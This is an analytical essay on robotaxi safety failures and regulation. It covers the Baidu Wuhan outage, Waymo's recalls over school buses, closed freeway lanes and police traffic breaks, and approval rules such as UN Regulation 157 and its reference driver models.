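Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported 100 days after the outage that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" and made them stop where they were (*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication breakdown likely, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Baidu had published neither the cause nor its fixes by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

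If the communication account is correct, Baidu's staff may have been unable to reach the Wuhan cars at all, a harder problem than in San Francisco, where Waymo's staff answered late. The location was also more dangerous, because a driver doing 80 km/h on an elevated road needs about 71 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. 凤凰网 reports that several drivers ran into the stationary robotaxis from behind.

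Chinese regulators reacted more strongly than California's. They suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026) and later resumed issuing them in some cities (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require an automated driving system to control the vehicle sensibly by itself when communication or remote assistance fails, which would rule out designs that leave the problem to remote staff.

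### Interference with first responders

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to KQED. San Francisco held its hearing on the power cut the next day. By June, Texas was introducing rules that require robotaxi operators to have licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

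On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The letter describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. NHTSA calls this a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

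These examples include opposite errors. A car that drives into an emergency scene should have stopped or turned away earlier, but a car that blocks an ambulance may need to move. A specification that required a stop whenever the software detected flashing lights would keep some cars out of emergency scenes but make blocked ambulances more common.

NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It threatened enforcement against developers that do not address significant safety concerns. But the letter names no company and sets no performance standard (Mondaq, 2026). The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* describes Waymo as the likely target because it has the largest US robotaxi fleet.

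Later in July, NHTSA invited comments on new federal guidance covering emergency responders and remote assistance. US Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would turn the request into specific duties. Operators would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of a closed area within two minutes of an official notice. The regulator would have two years to write minimum performance standards. California has had a 30-second rule for hotlines since 1 July 2026.

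Also in July, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled more than 100 vehicles because they could fail to identify smoke. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, one of them had driven into an active emergency scene. Making the cars more cautious about smoke could fix this, but might also make them stop for harmless steam.

### Braking for nothing

Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second in Tempe because it feared unnecessary braking. Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered dozens of injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash, from sudden stops and other mistakes by the vehicles, according to Engadget's summary of a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation based on US workplace-safety data. Sudden braking was the most common cause, often in response to debris that did not exist. Companies have to report only some injuries, so the data do not give a reliable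 injury rate.

Some sudden stops happen without a false detection. Zoox contractors told TechCrunch that the driving software sometimes shut down and stopped the vehicle abruptly. The regulator also spent four years investigating "phantom braking" in Tesla cars. University of California, Irvine researchers found that autonomous vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road.

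Designers can reduce needless stops by requiring the software to be more certain before it brakes hard, but the car will then miss more real hazards. Suppose a fleet encounters 100,100 objects that its software cannot identify with confidence. Of these, 100 are people in the car's path and 100,000 are harmless, such as plastic bags and clouds of steam. Two possible settings might give these results:

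| Setting | People the car brakes for | People it misses | Needless hard stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes when fairly unsure | 99 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Brakes only when more certain | 90 | 10 | 500 |

The more cautious setting protects nine more people but causes 4,500 more needless stops, or 500 for each additional person protected. If the car hits everyone it fails to stop for, and one needless stop in 500 leads to a rear-end collision, both settings result in the same number of crashes. The severity would still differ, since a pedestrian is usually hurt worse than someone inside a car hit from behind.

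Designers can partly avoid the trade-off by improving detection, which reduces both errors. A car can also slow down gently when its software has not yet identified an object, which gives the software more time to do so and gives drivers behind more time to react.

Waymo's confirmation checks involve the same trade-off, since they reduce the risk of crossing a dark junction at the wrong moment but cause more stops. Each stop also does more harm when many other cars have stopped. One car waiting for two minutes is usually a nuisance, but hundreds can block a city's emergency routes. A level of caution that suits an ordinary day may therefore be wrong in a power cut. In its filing, Waymo does not say how often its remote staff told a car not to cross. That figure would help to show how much safety Waymo gives up by asking less often.

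### What a test of halting should measure

Besides collisions, engineers should measure:

- **Where the car stops.** They should distinguish a parking space from a traffic lane, a junction, a railway crossing or an emergency entrance.
- **How long it stays there.** The longest stops matter as well as the average, because one long stop can do more harm than many short ones.
- **Whom it blocks.** A test could include an ambulance approaching from behind, a bus, and another robotaxi that needs the same space.
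- **How soon someone can move it.** The clock should start when a first responder first tries to move the car or contact the company, and stop when the road is clear.
- **What happens when many cars halt together.** Engineers should increase the number of cars while keeping the remote staff fixed, then repeat the test with no communication at all.

San Francisco firefighters' experience shows why tests of how long it takes to move a car need to be realistic. Firefighters may first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If a remote worker cannot move the car, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Any of these steps can fail, and a test with a company engineer standing by with a laptop would not measure the delay.

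Engineers can study mass halts in simulation, but drills would show whether telephones, staff and fire crews perform as the simulation assumes. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans, tabletop exercises and, where a city asks for them, exercises on real roads. It wants these requirements to grow with fleet size, which is sensible because an operator that doubles its fleet without adding remote staff could more than double its delays.

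California counts each stoppage as one event, whether it lasts two minutes or an hour, and includes cars parked out of the way. SFMTA asks for the duration and location of each stop, but Waymo treats both details as confidential in its regular reports to the commission.

Crash data cannot replace these measurements, because a crash while a car is stopped does not prove that the stop was a mistake. Of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, 82 (44%) happened while the Waymo car was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). In one of the year's crashes, a truck hit a Waymo car that was rightly waiting at a traffic light. To judge a stop, investigators need to know why the car stopped, how hard it braked and whether it could have waited somewhere safer.

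## School buses, roadworks and police directions: whether software fixes held

Uber and Cruise each reported that their updated software would have handled the original crash correctly. That does not show how the software will handle the next similar situation, which is bound to differ a little. Waymo's recalls provide better evidence, because its cars kept meeting school buses, roadworks and police officers after each fix.

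US manufacturers must notify NHTSA and the public of a safety defect even if they have already repaired every vehicle. In May 2025, for example, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with gates and chains, months after it had updated their software, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes months after*. It filed at least six recalls between then and November 2026:

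| Filed | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Software, completed December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Software, completed 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on operation by 20 April 2026, software to follow |
| June 2026 | Entered construction zones on freeways | Software, completed 29 June 2026 |
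| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until Waymo has a software fix |
| November 2026 | Moved off after losing sight of a police officer who had stopped them | Software, completed early November 2026 |

### School buses: two requirements in conflict

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus. Drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus but then drove around its front, near children who were getting off, and down its other side. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

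In Austin, bus cameras recorded more illegal passings. By 20 November, the school district, Austin ISD, had counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had to stay stopped for a loading school bus, but they also had to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which included school buses. After stopping, a car sometimes drove on because its software had determined that it was in the bus's way. The second requirement did not cause this until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

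Each requirement is sensible on its own, but the specification also had to rank them for when both applied. The update put the duty to stay stopped first. Engineers could have looked for the conflict before the August release by listing the requirements that might apply at the same moment. However, the release may not have caused every case. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passings since May 2025, so some may have happened before August.

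### School buses after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Austin ISD counted five more illegal passings after Waymo's assurance of 5 November, but some of those cars may not yet have had the update. The district also reported one passing on 1 December and others on 12 and 14 January 2026, which are better evidence that the problem continued because the update was complete by then.

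*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the NTSB's preliminary account of the 12 January case. An empty Waymo was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction, on a road with two lanes each way, and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied.

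In this case the car had stopped as required, but the agent gave it the wrong answer. Reordering two requirements in the software could not have prevented this. The design also seems to have lacked a safeguard, since one mistaken reply was enough to let the car drive past a loading bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that investigators were also looking into a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus on 25 March.

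On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy date of 17 November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The update therefore did not end the passings, but they may have become rarer. The August software had been in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy date, and NHTSA opened the query about 50 weeks after it. At a constant rate, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the remedy date. If, for example, there were 20 before and 21 after, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%, before allowing for school holidays or changes in fleet size.

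NHTSA has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers. They would also need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that figure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the criteria remote staff use to let a car proceed.

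Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited. The first passing that Waymo linked to the defect, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. A count of all the passings Waymo has found since March would be more informative, particularly as schools are closed for much of the summer.

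### Roadworks: a second recall for nearly the same behaviour

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the entrance ramps and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo stopped its freeway service again the next day.

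In the June recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cause was putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first fault is a conflict between two requirements, as when a car recognises a closure but steers into it to get away from merging traffic. The second is poor performance on one requirement, which seems to be what happened in Phoenix. Waymo does not say which fault affected each of the seven cars in California.

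The update addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

The fix held for a few months at most. In November, Waymo reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. In one incident, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had followed corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks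 Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and announced it the next day. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says that Waymo was still working on the remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from these events. The June recall was about "construction zones", while this one is about "closed freeway lanes", which could include a lane that police have closed after a crash. The new wording may mean that Waymo's original requirement was too narrow. But the Burlingame cars entered an ordinary construction closure, which the June update was supposed to cover, so that case suggests the software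 still met the original requirement poorly.

### Police who direct traffic by driving

The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, for instance while a crew clears debris further on. AutoSpies reports that the Waymo briefly used the shoulder, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, recalls that he stayed behind the police when he first met a traffic break in California, although he had never heard of one.

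A traffic break is an authorised override, but the officer gives the instruction by weaving across the freeway, without a sign or hand signal. A driver could not predict this movement from the ordinary rules. If any other car weaved like this, its driver might be drunk, and the safest response could be to pass it or get well away. Drivers normally make way for a police car with flashing lights, but that rule does not cover following one at 30 mph on an empty road.

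Waymo has not published a cause for this incident. If its software recognised the patrol cars and planned to overtake them anyway, the specification probably lacked a requirement for traffic breaks. If the requirement existed but the software classified the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic, Waymo implemented it poorly. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Police can run a traffic break on any stretch of freeway, so the update's focus on construction zones favours the first explanation.

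The other recall of 19 November concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, according to AutoSpies, a Waymo stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

This looks like a missing requirement. The car recognised the signal and obeyed it, but apparently nothing required it to keep obeying once the officer was out of view. An instruction to stop has to remain in force until the officer changes it or the car detects good evidence that the officer has left. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, because it discarded its record of a woman's earlier movements when it reclassified her.

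Waymo began installing its fix in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished in early November. NHTSA had written to all developers in July about their vehicles' interference with first responders. It is too early to judge whether the fix has held.

### A convincing retest

Engineers usually start by replaying the recorded failure with the new software. If the car still fails, the fix is wrong, but they learn little from a pass because they may have adjusted the software to that recording. The 12 January case would also be hard to reproduce in a replay that supplied the correct answer from remote assistance.

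The main part of a retest should therefore use situations that the engineers did not have when they wrote the fix. Someone outside the team should choose them and keep them secret until the software is final. For school buses, they could include:

- buses of different makes, approached from ahead, from behind and from a side street, as in Atlanta;
- a bus that takes several minutes to load a child in a wheelchair;
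- human drivers who pass the bus first, or wait behind the Waymo and sound their horns;
- an ambulance that needs the space where the Waymo has stopped;
- a remote worker who answers wrongly, late or not at all.

For roadworks, testers could vary the spacing of the cones, leave the closure out of the car's map and send other vehicles through the gap first. For police directions, they could hide the officer for two seconds and then for 20, replace one officer with another, or have a passer-by without authority wave the car through a red light.

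Tests that vary the situation can still miss faults if they all take place in the same artificial setting. A transport official from the Austin district described a four-hour session in which Waymo tested two cars with seven school buses of different makes, partly in a car park. The cars committed two or three more violations afterwards.

Engineers also have to check that the fix has not made something else worse. A car that now stays stopped for school buses should still make way for a city bus and an ambulance, and should drive on once the stop arm folds away. After the roadworks update, it should not brake hard for cones stacked on the shoulder. The August 2025 release is a good reason to run these checks after every change. Its engineers changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and the cars began to pass school buses.

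Even after a good retest, some rare failures will only show up on the road. Waymo's chief safety officer wrote in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. Suppose they meet 2,000 stopped buses a week and wrongly pass two of them, or 1 in 1,000. Waymo would need about 30,000 new encounters without a failure, or 15 weeks of driving, to claim with 95% confidence that an update had cut the rate to below 1 in 10,000. It began installing the school-bus update six days after a safety committee approved its release. Acting quickly was reasonable because the fault endangered children, but six days of driving could not have shown that the update worked. Until it has enough evidence, the company could keep its cars away from school buses at the busiest times, as the Austin district asked.

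California has set no such numerical standard for lifting its restriction on Waymo. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, and the Department of Motor Vehicles will then review the evidence.

### Waymo's crash record and the recurring failures

Waymo describes the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. It also cites its crash record, claiming in December 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter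 Understanding AI support the general claim that Waymo's cars are safer. By November 2026, according to Potter, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

Such figures compare crashes per mile driven, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads the analyst chooses. They also combine years of driving with different versions of the software. Waymo had offered passengers freeway rides for only a year when California stopped those rides, so freeways may contribute little to the average.

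None of this makes the record false, because a fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still make the same mistake around school buses every week. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and Waymo's cars had nine. If a school-bus defect caused one more, Waymo's advantage would fall only from 91% to 90%. A passing that injures nobody does not affect the figure, even if only luck prevented a collision. If one illegal passing in 1,000 led to a collision with a child, there would be about a 95% chance that 50 passings led to none. The absence of collisions so far is therefore weak evidence that the passings are safe.

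Comparisons with human drivers also hide how software repeats its mistakes. Human drivers pass school buses illegally too, as five did in Austin on 12 January, but each makes a separate decision. Waymo's cars run the same software, so one defect can affect all of them in the same place, and a road crew may well see the next car repeat the last one's mistake. Seven cars entered the same kind of closure in a day in May, and three did so together in November.

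Waymo's average crash record is a good argument against taking its cars off every street, because human drivers would replace many of them. But it does little to justify sending the cars past road crews before the company has fixed the recurring failure there. California's restriction reflects this difference by barring driverless Waymos from freeways while still letting them carry passengers on surface streets.

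## Approval rules: whose mistakes the vehicle must cope with

California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways after they had repeatedly driven into closed lanes. The European Union, Japan and many other countries check earlier, through type approval, which requires an authority to approve a vehicle's design before the manufacturer may sell it. The authority needs a rule, written in advance, for which mistakes by other people the vehicle has to handle. Some rules give speeds and times, while others compare the vehicle with a good human driver.

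### Pedestrians on roads that prohibit them

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems. These drive a car within its lane on motorways and similar roads, and the driver can do other things until the system asks them to take over. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph) and has allowed up to 130 km/h (81 mph) since January 2023.

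The regulation applies only to roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists. Anyone crossing such a road on foot is therefore usually breaking the law, apart from police officers, road workers and people whose cars have broken down. The system must still avoid hitting an "unobstructed crossing pedestrian". This requirement goes further than the "legal safety" described earlier, in which designers consider only law-abiding road users.

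The exact requirement is narrow, however. It applies when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the pedestrian is crossing at "not more than 5 km/h", and the car would otherwise hit them within 0.2 metres of the middle of its front. That leaves out:

- people who run, because 5 km/h is an adult's walking pace;
- people who come out from behind a vehicle or a barrier;
- people whom the car would hit off-centre (on a car 1.8 metres wide, the strip that counts is 22% of the front, whereas Euro NCAP tests points from 10% to 90% of the way across);
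- everyone, once the car is going faster than 60 km/h.

At higher speeds, the system only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The Tesla that killed a man on a freeway in Vallejo was travelling at about 113 km/h. This regulation does not cover its driver-assistance system, but a lane keeping system at that speed would not have been strictly required to avoid him.

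A running pedestrian leaves the car much less time to stop. Suppose a pedestrian enters a lane 3.5 metres wide, and a car doing 60 km/h is on course to hit them in the middle of it. Walking at 5 km/h, the pedestrian takes 1.26 seconds to get there, while the car covers 21 metres. The car needs 17.4 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it can just stop in time if it reacts within about 0.2 seconds. Running at 10 km/h, the pedestrian gets there in half the time, while the car covers only 10.5 metres. With the same reaction time, the car hits them at about 47 km/h. To avoid the runner, the system has to respond while they are still on the hard shoulder. The regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians, but it doesn't specify how early the car must slow down.

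The regulation accepts that the system may not always avoid a collision with people outside the stated conditions. The system must still act to minimise the risk, and it must not switch itself off or "unreasonably switch the control strategy". The manufacturer must demonstrate this to the approval authority, which reviews the documents and carries out spot checks. A design like Uber's in Tempe, which suppressed braking for a second in an emergency, would be hard to defend under this rule. The rule is a weak version of the "otherwise" clause that every specification needs, because it requires the system to keep acting to reduce the risk to a runner but does not say how much the car must slow down.

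### Drivers who cut in, brake or speed

A driver who cuts in closely may be breaking the law, but Regulation 157 does not make the system's duty depend on that. The system must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The first term on the right comes from the braking distance. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs a distance of v²/(2 × 6) to lose a closing speed of v, and at that closing speed it would cover the distance in v/(2 × 6) seconds. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before braking.

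At a closing speed of 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, the threshold is 8.33/12 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 metres. At 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.74 seconds and the gap is 29 metres.

Just below the threshold, the specific duty to avoid the collision disappears, although the danger has hardly changed. If the time to collision is 0.9 seconds at a closing speed of 30 km/h, a car with the assumed delay and braking hits the other car at a closing speed of about 14 km/h. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared avoids it. Some collisions below the threshold are therefore physically avoidable, and for these the regulation has a more general duty: the system must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. A manufacturer could not easily justify a system that was deliberately designed not to attempt avoidance at 1.03 seconds,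 but the authority would have to show that the car could have avoided the collision.

The formula also applies only if the other car keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The requirement therefore does not cover a driver who swerves across suddenly.

Only the regulation's general duties cover a driver who cuts in close and then brakes hard. A separate clause requires the system to cope with full braking by the car ahead, but not if that car has just cut in and taken away the safe following distance. Fraudsters use this manoeuvre to stage crashes for insurance money, so it is easy to foresee.

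Regulation 157 deals with speeding more directly. Before a routine lane change, the system may detect nobody approaching from behind in the lane it wants to enter. It must then assume that a car is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. It may move across only if that driver could keep a safe gap without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. The calculation also assumes that the sensors detect this imagined car's full width for at least a second while the system's car moves towards the lane marking. The other driver then has 0.4 seconds to start braking after the system's car begins to cross the marking. The required range is

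0.4 × Δv + Δv² / (2 × 3) + v × 1 s

where v is the system's own speed and Δv is how much faster the other car is travelling. Suppose the system is doing 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 130. If it could assume that everyone obeyed the limit, its sensors would need to reach back 43 metres. Because it has to assume a car doing 160 km/h, they need to reach 81 metres.

This is a good model for specifying rule-breakers because the regulation defines the worst behaviour to assume from the other driver, and engineers can work out what that requires of the sensors. A driver doing 180 km/h clearly falls outside that assumption.

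These figures come from the 2023 text. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the regulations that WP.29, the UN's vehicle-rules forum, might amend in June 2026.

### "Reasonably foreseeable and preventable"

Regulation 157 also forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Japan's transport ministry used a similar phrase in its 2018 guidelines for automated vehicles, and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association developed it into a safety evaluation framework. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard on choosing test situations for an ADS, builds on that work.

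The framework asks whether designers could reasonably have expected the situation, and whether a competent and careful driver could have avoided the collision. The answers give four combinations:

| Foreseeable? | Preventable? | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A car cuts in, leaving time to brake | Avoid the collision |
| Yes | No | A car cuts in half a second before impact | Reduce the harm |
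| No | Yes | A vehicle of an unknown kind pulls out slowly | Learn from it and prevent a repeat |
| No | No | A light aircraft lands just ahead | Support the people affected, for example through insurance |

To decide what is foreseeable, researchers record real traffic. For each cut-in, they can measure the gap, the closing speed and how quickly the car moved sideways. They choose a cut-off, such as the 99th percentile, and treat anything more extreme as unforeseeable. Because recorded traffic includes illegal driving, an offence counts as foreseeable unless it is very rare, and the law affects the boundary only by influencing how people drive.

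The cut-off is less strict than it sounds. If designers cover 99% of the range for each of three independent measurements, they cover 0.99³, or about 97%, of cut-ins. A fleet that meets 1,000 cut-ins a day would meet about 30 that its designers had classed as unforeseeable.

Rare behaviour causes a different problem, because its absence from recorded driving doesn't prove that it never happens. Suppose researchers record 100,000 km of motorway driving without meeting a pedestrian. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the rate is below about three encounters per 100,000 km. A fleet that drives 100 million km a year could still meet up to about 3,000 pedestrians in that time.

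An event also becomes less foreseeable as its description becomes more detailed. The exact sequence in the Cruise crash was hard to foresee, but designers could easily have foreseen that someone might be under the car after a collision. Manufacturers should therefore have to apply the foreseeability test to broad categories of events as well as exact sequences.

British courts made a similar distinction long before automated driving. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), a bus hit a woman who came out from behind a stationary taxi while crossing against the lights. Lord Uthwatt held that a driver need not anticipate every kind of folly, but may not ignore the kinds that experience shows to be common. Engineers look for a percentile because they have to apply this test in advance to millions of encounters, whereas a judge applies it after a crash to one driver and one pedestrian.

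### Two model drivers, two boundaries

Whether a collision counts as preventable depends on the reference driver model. Regulation 157 includes two such models as guidance for cut-ins and similar situations, and Waymo uses its model of an attentive driver for the same purpose in its own tests.

The driver in the simpler of the two models can only brake. The driver notices that the other car has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, spends 0.4 seconds judging the risk, and starts braking 0.75 seconds after that. The braking takes another 0.6 seconds to reach 7.6 metres per second squared. This driver considers a cut-in dangerous only if the time to collision is below two seconds.

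The other model driver anticipates the danger and brakes gently at first. They compare the gap with the distance they would need if the other car braked hard, allowing for their own reaction time of 0.75 seconds and comfortable braking at 4 metres per second squared.

Suppose the driver is doing 60 km/h, and a car doing 30 km/h starts moving into the lane. Under the simpler model, this counts as dangerous once the gap is under about 17 metres. The anticipating driver begins to slow down when the gap is under about 46 metres, so it may avoid a collision that would count as unpreventable under the simpler model. If an authority lets the manufacturer choose between the two models, the manufacturer partly decides which collisions count as preventable.

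Both models represent human drivers, but according to the regulation, an automated system may be able to avoid some collisions that a human could not. The general duty to avoid any safely avoidable collision could cover these collisions. Without that duty, a manufacturer whose sensors react in a fifth of a second might only have to meet a standard written for drivers who take more than a second.

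### The EU and UN rules for driverless vehicles

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 covers the type approval of fully automated vehicles, including in cities, where there are more pedestrians and junctions than on motorways. It requires an automated driving system to cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical situations in its operational design domain. It also sets performance requirements, tests and parameters for traffic situations, and requires the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

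The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the tests listed in a European Commission draft dealt mainly with other vehicles and didn't cover pedestrians and cyclists well enough for urban driving. If tests rarely include pedestrians, approval depends heavily on the manufacturer's own list of what pedestrians might do.

The European Union's 2026 amendment to the regulation added a new definition of an ADS's "tactical function", which includes "choosing the proper speed". The definition makes clear that the system decides the approach speed, but it does not oblige a car to slow down beside a queue of vehicles outside a school, like the one in Santa Monica.

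WP.29 adopted a UN regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185, as it is numbered, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of the formal notification, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. UN News (2026) had expected a wait of about a month.

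WP.29 also prepared a parallel "global technical regulation" for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under the draft, as quoted in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision". The ADS must also detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid.

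The word "cause" is hard to apply when the other person has broken a rule. If a pedestrian steps out against a signal, a manufacturer could argue that she caused the collision. The duty to brake for her would then have to come from the other clauses, particularly the requirement that an ADS drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, who would brake for someone crossing illegally.

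The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main US industry group, has the opposite worry. It supports the UN text overall but calls this clause an absolute ban that no system could meet, because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and vehicles can't stop instantly. It would prefer a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. Using Regulation 157's wording would also resolve much of the objection, because that wording covers only foreseeable and preventable collisions.

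Another clause in the draft requires a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directs otherwise. It would have applied to Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, which dragged a woman after it had stopped. The Alliance objects that a road safety agent may take a long time to arrive.

The draft calls for simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and lets authorities demand further tests or audits. But Sidley notes that it sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The draft guidance on the "competent and careful" standard does not prescribe a method either, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Manufacturers may compare their system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour in some other way, or combine the two. They must explain their choice and take account of national differences.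 These differences matter for behaviour such as jaywalking, which is much more common in some cities than in others.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must be written with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use will make the roads safer overall. The Act itself doesn't specify walking speeds or braking times. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

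British drivers already have to meet nearly the same standard, because careless driving means driving below the level expected of a competent and careful driver. Decades of court decisions about pedestrians who step into the road have partly defined that level. But those decisions concern whether one driver was at fault, not how many such collisions are acceptable across a fleet or how an engineer should test for them in advance.

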